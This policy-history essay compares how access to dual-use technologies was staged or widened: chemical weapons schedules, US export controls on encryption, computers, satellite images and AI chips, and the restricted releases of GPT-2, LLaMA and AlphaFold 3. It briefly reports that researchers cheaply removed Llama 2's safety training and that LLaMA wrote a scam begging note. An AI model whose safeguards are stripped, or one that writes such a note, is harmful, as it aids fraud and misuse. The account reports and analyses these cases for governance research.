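Saxitoxin, a poison that accumulates in shellfish, is on Schedule 1, but laboratories need tiny amounts of it for medical and diagnostic tests, and waiting 30 days for each shipment was a nuisance. Since 31 October 1999, members have been able to send each other up to 5 mg for such purposes, as long as they give notice by the time of the transfer. The date is given in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections. The 1999 change widened the exemption about as carefully as possible, because it covered one chemical, in a stated amount and for a stated use, and still left a record of each transfer.

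In November 2019 member states added chemicals to Schedule 1 for the first time. Most were Novichok-type nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and the rest were a group of toxic carbamates. The schedule's existing limits applied to them once the changes took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack that prompted the additions. The OPCW (2020) explained to governments how to declare any facilities that made these chemicals.

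### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW supervised their removal and destruction. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The government denied responsibility. Syria had either kept some of its arsenal or made more. Sarin was on Schedule 1, and using it in an attack was far outside any permitted purpose, but it was not at the sites Syria had shown inspectors.

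OPCW investigators also attributed several chlorine attacks to Syrian forces, including one in Douma that killed 43 people in 2018. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules, and so is not subject to their ceilings, because water companies and factories worldwide need it by the tonne. Its use as a weapon was illegal only under the general rule about purpose, which investigators could apply only after people had died.

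In March 2018 somebody put a Novichok agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived. That summer Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. The agent was not yet on Schedule 1, so nobody had to declare its production under Part VI. Even if it had been listed, a small laboratory could have made enough to fill a perfume bottle and stayed well below the 100 g threshold.

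Extending the list helped less than hoped. When the OPCW analysed samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who was poisoned in August 2020, it found a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list. A list names molecules or families of molecules, so chemists can look for variants just outside it.

### Purpose, quantity and place

Limits on where research happens were the easiest to check. WHO's inspectors know which two buildings to visit, and the OPCW's know which reaction vessels to measure. Limits on quantity are nearly as easy to check at a declared site, much as IAEA safeguards work best for numbered fuel elements in a known reactor. Limits on purpose were by far the hardest to check. The Court's judgment came 27 years after JARPA began, and four of its sixteen judges disagreed.

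But the failures happened mostly where nobody was measuring, as with Syria's hidden sarin and the forgotten vials. A ban that relied only on lists and ceilings would also not have covered the chlorine in Douma or the Novichok in Salisbury. The purpose rule covered both because it applies to every toxic chemical in any amount, so it is worth having even though inspectors can rarely enforce it in advance.

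The Court and the drafters of the chemical annex made purpose checkable in much the same way, by comparing the amount used with the amount the declared aim requires. This works only if researchers state their aim in enough detail for an outsider to estimate how much it requires, and if the outsider can find out how much they used. Japan met both conditions in the whaling case because it had published a research plan and counted the whales it took.

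## Encryption, fast computers and satellite images, 1992–2025: access widened as foreign supply grew

Quantity limits can work for nerve agents, which inspectors can weigh, but not for encryption software, because anyone with one copy can make more. American officials instead limited the strength of exported software and which foreign customers could have stronger versions. They put comparable limits on fast computers and on the sharpness of satellite images. They later relaxed all three sets of limits, partly because foreign buyers could get similar products elsewhere.

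Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law long classed it as a munition. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used 40-year-old rules to block practically all encryption exports. On 17 July 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to loosen the rules. According to Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption*, published at the time, the State Department would approve mass-market programs that used either of two named ciphers with a key of "less than 40 bits", though in practice the department allowed 40. Critics told Garfinkel that such a short key would give users a false sense of security.

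### How long a key lasts

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. An attacker who knows no shortcut must try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles their number:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys,

2⁵⁶ ≈ 72 quadrillion keys, or 65,536 times as many.

The 56-bit figure matters because the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's own cipher since 1977, used keys of that length. In 1997 the security company RSA began offering prizes to anyone who could find keys of various lengths. The Cambridge computer scientist Richard Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, collected the results:

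| Date | Key length | Computers used | Time to find the key | Average keys tried per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40 bits | A cluster at Berkeley and some other machines | 3.5 hours | 28 million |
| Early 1997 | 48 bits | Up to 5,000 at once | 13 days | 144 million |
| Spring 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | Up to 14,000 in a day | About 90 days | 4.8 billion |
| Early 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | Volunteers' computers | 39 days | 19 billion |
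| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 89 billion |
| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | The same machine and volunteers' computers | 22 hours | 199 billion |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built the machine that won the July 1998 contest. It cost well under $250,000, and nearly 100,000 personal computers joined it for the 1999 contest, according to EFF (1999). The 1999 team was a little lucky to find the key after trying only 22% of the possibilities. Working alone, the machine would have needed about nine days to try every 56-bit key, 12 seconds to try every 40-bit key and about 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key.

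Police and privacy campaigners drew opposite conclusions from these contests. Justice Department officials told Congress in 1997 that detectives could not hope to stop a kidnapping if thousands of computers took months to read one message. Both sides were right about the arithmetic, because a 56-bit key was too weak to protect a bank from a well-funded thief but too strong for police who needed to read many messages quickly. Keys of that length also offered less protection every year as computers became faster.

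### From key recovery to open export

The Clinton administration responded with key recovery, a system in which a third party would keep a spare key so that officials with legal authority could read a message without the user's knowledge. In November 1996 the President moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December, let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop products with it. A company had to submit a business plan, which officials estimated would take 40 hours to write, and show progress every six months. The offer was due to end after two years.

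The government was giving access in return for a promise about future products, and the bargain did not last. A series of exceptions for particular customers came first:

| Date of rule | Main exports newly allowed without an individual licence |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | 56-bit products from companies that promise to develop key recovery; stronger products that already have it |
| September 1998 | Any key length for banks in listed countries |
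| December 1998 | 56-bit products without the promise; any key length for foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and for insurers, health organisations and online merchants in listed countries |
| January 2000 | Any key length for non-government users; retail products for everyone |
| October 2000 | Any key length for governments in the European Union and eight other countries |

Most of these exports needed a one-time technical review, and none could go to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria.

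The exceptions depended heavily on purpose. Under the December 1998 rule (Federal Register, 1998), an online shop could use strong encryption for orders and payments but not for general messages. Foreign drug companies did not count as health organisations. These conditions would have been hard to check, since an encrypted order looks much like an encrypted letter. The government dropped most of them 13 months later. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, merged the exceptions into a general permission for non-government customers. It also let programmers put freely available source code on the internet without review if they emailed the bureau the web address.

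### The foreign products

Industry had long argued that the controls hurt American sellers without keeping strong encryption from foreigners. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tested part of this claim by counting encryption products made outside the United States. They found 805 from 35 countries, up from 656 in a December 1997 survey. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. They judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality on average.

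They also describe how a German company, Brokat, took half of the European internet banking market after offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Some of the foreign supply may therefore have existed because of the controls, but foreign supply did not disappear once they were gone. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the count 17 years later and found 546 products from outside the United States, about two-thirds of the total.

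There are reasons to be careful with these counts. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning for looser controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. The counts also don't show how many people used each product. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than advertised. A criminal who wanted strong encryption in 1999 could find it, but most people used whatever came with their browser. The controls therefore probably still weakened protection for ordinary foreign users, whom the government was not worried about.

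When President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, he declared that these exports might harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the usual rules on foreign availability would not apply. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), several of the 45 people and organisations that commented on the regulation asked the bureau to restore the foreign-availability rules, but it did not.

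The government also tried to reduce foreign supply by agreement. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and related technology, agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. The agreement left each country to decide what to license and did not bind producers outside the group. By January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration was promising that American companies would not be at a disadvantage if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption. That October, according to its *Revisions to Encryption Items*, the bureau extended the permission to government customers in the EU and countries such as Japan and Australia. In practice, foreign availability had become a reason to widen access, despite the President's declaration.

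### Two court cases about source code

A lawsuit added to the pressure from foreign competition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. A judge ruled in his favour in August 1997 but suspended her order during the government's appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

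On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the regulations made scientists seek permission before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. She concluded that they were an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. Her ruling covered source code, which programmers write and read, but did not settle the status of the machine-readable version. According to Internet Library, Judge Bright joined her because source code lets programmers communicate, but he also saw merit in the dissent. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, considered encryption code mainly a tool for making a computer do something.

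That ruling never became binding precedent. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The government then changed its rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a final decision on the constitutional question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar complaint. He could send foreigners a printed textbook chapter containing encryption source code, but he needed a licence to post the same code on his website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should also consider what the code does, and that national security can justify some regulation. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

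So the two courts made it riskier for the government to restrict publication of source code, but they did not forbid export controls on encryption products. That distinction may matter for AI weights, which people run but hardly ever read. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits helped widen access. The administration announced its new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory, but by then Congress was also considering bills to loosen the controls, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes.

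US export rules treated source code printed on paper differently from the same code on disks. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular email encryption program, used this difference to carry its source code out of the United States as printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program, apparently without breaking any law.

### Weak keys in 2015

Browsers and web servers select an encryption method at the start of each connection. In the 1990s engineers added deliberately weak "export-grade" methods so that American servers could connect to foreigners' browsers. These methods limited message keys to 40 bits and the longer type of key used to exchange them to 512 bits. Many servers still accepted these weak methods 15 years after the export limits ended.

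In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker between a user and a website could make some browsers, including Apple's and Android's, accept a 512-bit RSA key that the browser had not requested. Anyone could break such a key in a few hours for about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the encrypted websites in an early scan were vulnerable.

That May, another group disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, a different method of exchanging keys. It worked against 8.4% of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable sites used the same 512-bit prime number, and after a week of calculation on that number, the group could break each new connection in about a minute.

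Software makers soon fixed their browsers, so the damage was probably small. But the flaws put Americans at risk too, even though the rules had applied only to exports. After officials repealed the limit, the weak code stayed in use until thousands of server owners removed it.

### Fast computers and four tiers of countries

Computers posed a more familiar problem. Weapons designers use fast machines to simulate nuclear explosions, and so do engineers and weather forecasters for their own work. The Clinton administration announced a new system in October 1995 that combined a speed limit with a class for each country. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second:

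| Tier | Examples | Licence needed above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
| 2 | South Korea, most of Latin America | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Israel, Russia | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users, 2,000 for military and weapons users |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost all exports barred |

For computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, whether a sale to Russia was legal depended on the customer, and the seller had to work out who that was. The risk became obvious within about a year. In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, boasted that his weapons laboratories had bought American supercomputers. Silicon Graphics had sold four machines to the laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, and IBM computers had reached the one at Arzamas-16 through a Russian dealer. Nobody had obtained the licences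 required for sales to weapons laboratories.

An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over this leakage in 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million, and Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003. In late 1997, before either plea, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to object, so sellers no longer had the final say on whether a customer was acceptable.

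The thresholds soon began to rise. These are the limits for Tier 3:

| Announced | Civilian users (MTOPS) | Military and weapons users (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Some increase was needed to keep the rule from covering ordinary machines. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement boasting that the government had classed its new personal computer as a weapon. Customers could also link many ordinary machines to do the work of one large one. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that "the secret here is the chips, not the box", according to EE Times' *Vienna agreement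 loosens some exports*. His department expected to phase out the computer controls eventually.

The evidence of foreign supply was weaker for fast computers than for encryption. A Stanford University study had helped justify the 1995 limits by arguing that fast computers were becoming too widely available to control. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the study lacked empirical support and had not examined what countries of concern could do with the machines. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, with limited competition from Japan and Germany. Much of what looked like foreign supply was therefore American equipment, which the United States could still have controlled to some extent. By 2002 clusters of ordinary computers had strengthened the case for higher limits, but no study had shown that faster computers were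 any less useful to weapons designers.

### Country tiers return for AI chips

On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to the chips that train and run advanced AI. The United States and 18 allies had nearly free access. About two dozen countries, including China and Russia, remained under existing bans or near-bans. The rest, most of the world, each faced a ceiling on total imports equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2027. The ceilings did not apply to data centres built by companies that met security conditions, or to orders of up to about 1,700 such chips a year for each buyer.

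The ceilings on total purchases addressed the weakness Reinsch had described. A limit on the speed of one machine does little if buyers can connect thousands of permitted chips. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some closed AI models. It exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. These exemptions were in effect a foreign-availability test that also covered domestic suppliers.

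Nvidia and several governments objected. Countries such as Poland and Switzerland were unhappy to be in the middle group. Opponents also argued that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Chinese ones. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

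The argument about Chinese chips rested largely on a forecast. A Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sold. The department had warned in May that anyone using Huawei's most advanced AI chips might be breaking American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. If that warning deterred buyers, it reduced the foreign supply that supposedly justified looser controls. Acting before a competitor is established may still be sensible, but a forecast of supply is much easier to exaggerate than a count of products already on sale.

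### Satellite images

The *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act* of 1992 allowed the Commerce Department to license private companies to photograph the Earth from space, on conditions that protected national security. France was already selling images in which each pixel covered 10 metres of ground, and Russia had begun to sell old spy-satellite photographs that showed details about 2 metres across. In 1994 the Clinton administration opened the way to licences for 1-metre images, and the first American satellite to take them commercially went into orbit in 1999.

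For years American companies had to blur satellite images with pixels smaller than half a metre before selling them to ordinary customers. In 2014 the US Commerce Department reduced this limit to a quarter of a metre after DigitalGlobe complained of growing foreign competition. Halving the pixel size quadruples the number of pixels covering an object. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 8 pixels at 1 metre, 32 at half a metre and 130 at a quarter of a metre.

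The government could also order a company to stop photographing an area during a crisis. In 2001, during the war in Afghanistan, it instead bought exclusive rights to one satellite's images of the country. The purchase temporarily kept the images from journalists and enemies without an order that someone might have challenged in court.

In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Officials set the limit at 2 metres. By the early 2010s a European company was selling half-metre images of the same area. Archaeologists at Oxford who wanted to record damage to ancient sites pressed the government to take notice, but it did not lower the limit to 0.4 metres until 2020. The change came about eight years late because no official had to check for foreign images on a fixed schedule.

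In the same year the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the part of the Commerce Department that issues the licences, extended the idea to every satellite operator:

| Tier | Who else can supply comparable images? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers that need no American licence | General duties only |
| 2 | Only other American licence holders | The government may also limit operations during a crisis |
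| 3 | Nobody | As for Tier 2, plus temporary conditions set for the particular system |

A system that produces a new kind of image starts in Tier 3. It can move to Tier 2 if another American company starts selling such images, and to Tier 1 once a foreign company does. The temporary conditions normally last one year and can be extended to a total of three. Unlike under an ordinary foreign-availability test, a restriction can therefore lapse even if nobody else in the world sells such images. The Defense Department may know more about the danger by then, but the rule does not require it to find the images harmless first.

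In August 2023 NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions from existing licences, including worldwide limits on some radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud. The American company Umbra then began selling radar images that show details as small as 16 centimetres. Here too, the government loosened its limits after a foreign supplier, Finland's ICEYE, had become a strong competitor in radar.

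The American government can still restrict images it has paid for. In March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through a government programme, although the licensing rules had not changed.

### What foreign availability measures

Under the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, officials had to determine whether foreign suppliers offered enough of an item, at comparable quality, to make an American control ineffective, not just whether foreign versions existed. The President could still keep the control if removing it would harm national security. The test was useful for judging whether a control still worked, but not how dangerous the item was.

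The case for a restriction depends on how many people can get the technology from foreign suppliers, and whether they are the dangerous ones. In the first section's worked example, immediate release was worth 8 and staging was worth 11 − 10P, where P is the chance that a dangerous technology gets out anyway. If foreign companies will sell it whatever the home government does, P is 1 and staging is worth only 1. Dropping the restriction is then sensible, although the expected harm is still 10. This calculation leaves out any benefit that people get from the foreign product. If foreign suppliers reach only some of the people the rule was meant to exclude, P might rise from 0.1 to 0.25. Staging would then be worth 8.5, still slightly more than release.

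A government that relies on this test also gives up some control over how fast access widens. If two countries each loosen their rules because the other might, access can expand quickly without either learning anything about the risk. Agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement are meant to prevent this, but Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market encryption in December 2000, two years after agreeing on it.

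Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule for moving a sandbox's boundary, foreign availability would not count as evidence. That seems too strict for encryption in 1999, when foreign companies were outside the boundary and keeping it had drawbacks and little remaining benefit. The same problem arises for AI when open-weight models follow restricted ones after a lag.

Soon after the January 2000 rule, American courts began to report how often police wiretaps ran into encryption. Until 2012 they reported no case in which encryption had stopped investigators from reading the messages, and that year they reported four. These figures cover only court-approved wiretaps, and the NSA does not publish what it can no longer read abroad. The figures suggest that the harm to policing was slow to appear, but the officials who opened exports in 2000 could not have known that.

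## AI models, 2019–2024: staged release and research-only licences

American officials could change the export rules for encryption, but they could not retrieve a program that somebody abroad had already copied. AI developers have the same problem with weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. From 2019 to 2024, several developers tried to give researchers access before everyone else. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. Google DeepMind kept AlphaFold 3, a biology model, on its own servers for half a year before giving academics the weights.

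### Handing over a model, or lending it

A developer that hands over a model's weights loses control of them, because the recipient can copy them, pass them on and retrain the model to do things it used to refuse. In October 2023 researchers reported that they had undone the safety training of a chat version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200. Taking down the developer's download page does not remove the copies people already have.

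If the developer instead runs the model on its own servers, users send questions over the internet and receive only the answers. The developer can close an account, add a filter or switch the model off. It can also read users' questions, which gives some evidence of their purposes.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) built a general approach on this difference. Shevlane thought developers had focused too much on which information about a model to publish. When a tool has both good and bad uses, publishing more or less information about it cannot allow only the good ones. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot.

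Structured access lets people use a model without learning enough to rebuild it. Use controls limit who may use it and for what, through the model's training or procedures such as vetting. Other controls stop users from modifying or reproducing the model to escape those limits. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 only through its servers. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. A developer could probably get approval for a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but OpenAI did not want anyone to build one that would discuss any topic.

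Withdrawing access stops only future use. Users keep the answers they have already received and can train another model on them. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University used one of OpenAI's hosted models to generate 52,000 worked examples for less than $500, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them to make a chatbot called Alpaca. Shevlane had suggested capping the number of questions each user could ask to prevent this kind of copying, but 52,000 examples is not many for a paying customer.

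The approach also gives developers a lot of power over everyone else. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that publishing weights gives people freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. That is a good answer if such bodies exist, but OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3 itself.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In February 2019 it published the smallest version and withheld the rest, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this an experiment and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model. The full version produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

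OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger version of the model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Evidence OpenAI considered | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Its own samples, and a trial generator of product reviews | Convincing text was possible, with some selection |
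| May | 355 million | Ease of use, signs of misuse, demand, and how soon others would match it | Less risk than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | Readers' trust in the text, and tests of detectors | 72% of one group found GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for the *New York Times* |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Credibility by model size, extremist uses, and signs of misuse | Slightly more credible text, usable propaganda, and "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

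(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Four research institutions studied the largest model before its release. Cornell University tested whether people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the model's text. OpenAI also wrote a non-commercial agreement for sharing models with such partners, which created a small research exemption within the staged release.

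Detection was the least encouraging result. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but in November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts (an assumed figure), it would catch 9,500 machine posts and flag 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be right. If it classified 99.9% of both human and machine posts correctly, 91% of its alarms would be right.

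OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the Cornell results at different times. In August it wrote that findings on credible fake text had made it more cautious. In November people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. This is sensible if the 774-million model was already available and harmless, but a developer that always compares its next model with the last one it released can justify any total increase by dividing it into enough steps.

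OpenAI's search for misuse also had limits. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, its fuller report on the project, describes monitoring online communities for signs of misuse. OpenAI could not see what people typed into the model once they had the weights. It found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code for doing so and no cases of it, and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

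### Two students and $50,000

In August OpenAI noted that nobody had publicly released a model as large as its biggest, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Within days, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues announced a 1.5-billion-parameter copy in *OpenGPT-2* and published its weights, more than two months before OpenAI published its own. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model, and gathered their own web pages by following links on Reddit, as OpenAI had. Google donated the computing, worth about $50,000. On most test texts their model predicted words about as well as the original.

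Gokaslan and colleagues argued that so many people could replicate GPT-2 that withholding the model achieved little, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers, without success. By contrast, the AI company Hugging Face and the makers of Grover delayed releasing their largest models, and a student in Munich who had announced plans to release his own copy of GPT-2 changed his mind after talking to OpenAI.

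There is no public sign that the largest weights leaked from OpenAI or its partners, or that a partner misused them. From August either would have mattered less, because anyone could download a substitute. OpenAI's result on the evidence test is mixed. It looked for evidence at every step and published what it found, including unwelcome findings, but never stated in advance which finding would stop the next release. It also chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

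In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, about 1/74 of the value of the computing used at Brown. After GPT-2, OpenAI withheld the weights of its main language models, and it did not publish those of another large language model until August 2025.

### LLaMA's research licence

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), explained that few researchers could study large language models because of the resources needed to run them. *LLaMA* (2023), the accompanying paper, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger.

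Meta chose a non-commercial licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply through a form for a copy of the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The restriction covered only the weights, and Meta published the program for running them under an ordinary open-source licence.

About a week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A researcher compared the files with the official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, as *Runaway LLaMA* describes.

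LLaMA's small size made the leak more useful. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would need 350 gigabytes of memory, while the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA would need 26. Within days of the leak, hobbyists had a program that stored each parameter in about half a byte, which reduced that model to roughly 6.5 gigabytes, small enough to run on a good laptop.

### The leak and Meta's own decisions

The leak gave LLaMA to people who had not applied or would not have qualified, and it ended Meta's power to refuse them. But not every use of LLaMA that raised concern depended on the leak. In June, two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, cited two such uses in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). One was writing profiles and conversations for the dating app Tinder, which probably did depend on the leak. The other was Alpaca, which Stanford had taken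 offline after it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca did not need the leak, because Meta had invited academics to apply for access.

The senators had a better case about Meta's own choices. Meta could have let researchers use LLaMA on its servers, and the senators asked whether it had considered this. It had also built few safeguards into LLaMA, which wrote a note posing as someone's son begging for money after ChatGPT refused the same request. The senators also acknowledged in their letter that outsiders with the full model could find flaws that would be hard to find in a closed one.

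Meta kept its release approach after the files began circulating. On 6 March it told Reuters that the approach let it "balance responsibility and openness" (Nellis, *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*). It repeated its commitment to open science after the senators' letter, VentureBeat reported.

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and allowed commercial use free of charge, except mainly by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which needed separate permission. Users also could not use its output to improve rival language models. The release was Meta's choice, since the leaked files were of the old model and Meta could have kept the new one on its servers. It had also begun training Llama 2 in January, before the leak. The leak may still have encouraged a looser licence by showing how much outsiders would build. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version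 of Llama 2 because it had not had time to test it enough for harmful behaviour.

LLaMA failed the leakage test within about a week. Whoever posted the link had presumably got the files from an approved user or been one, and an approved user who did that would also have committed diversion. Failure was likely with so many recipients. Suppose that each approved user has a one in 1,000 chance of passing on the file (an invented figure). With 1,000 users, the chance that at least one does so is

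1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With two holders, as for smallpox virus, it would be 0.002. Meta said in July that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, but did not say how many it had approved. One leak is enough to defeat the access restrictions, because a copied file works as well as the original.

Meta's research licence did not specify what finding would justify commercial use, so LLaMA, like hemp, passes the evidence test only because there was no standard to meet. Later licences restricted some uses but were no easier to enforce. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta replied that such use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. In August 2026 Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial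 use. Willison (2026) welcomed the change as an improvement on the old Llama terms.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures that proteins form with DNA and other molecules, including drugs. DeepMind published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without the code or weights, although it had released the code of AlphaFold 2. Scientists could use it free on a web server, but only for non-commercial work. The server initially allowed ten predictions a day. At first, users could also choose small molecules only from a short list, so they could not test new drug candidates.

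DeepMind initially offered AlphaFold 3 only through a server, mostly for commercial reasons. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to design drugs, and DeepMind said the server balanced research access against commercial interests, according to a passage from *Nature* quoted by Human Progress. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the published results, and DeepMind soon promised to release the model within six months.

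Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights on 11 November 2024, according to an update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use. To get the weights, academics had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, according to Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024). The terms limit both the weights and the model's output to non-commercial work by or for organisations such as universities and charities, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*.

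By then others had built similar models from the published description. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024 for non-commercial use. On 9 September the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which drug companies could use on its website, and it later put the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Chai Discovery reported that, on a standard test of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, Chai-1 placed 77% of the molecules correctly, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. That difference of about four molecules shows only that the two were close. Later in November researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, with its weights and training code, for any use, including commercial work, and reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. In June 2025 its successor, Boltz-2, added predictions of how tightly a drug candidate binds to its target.

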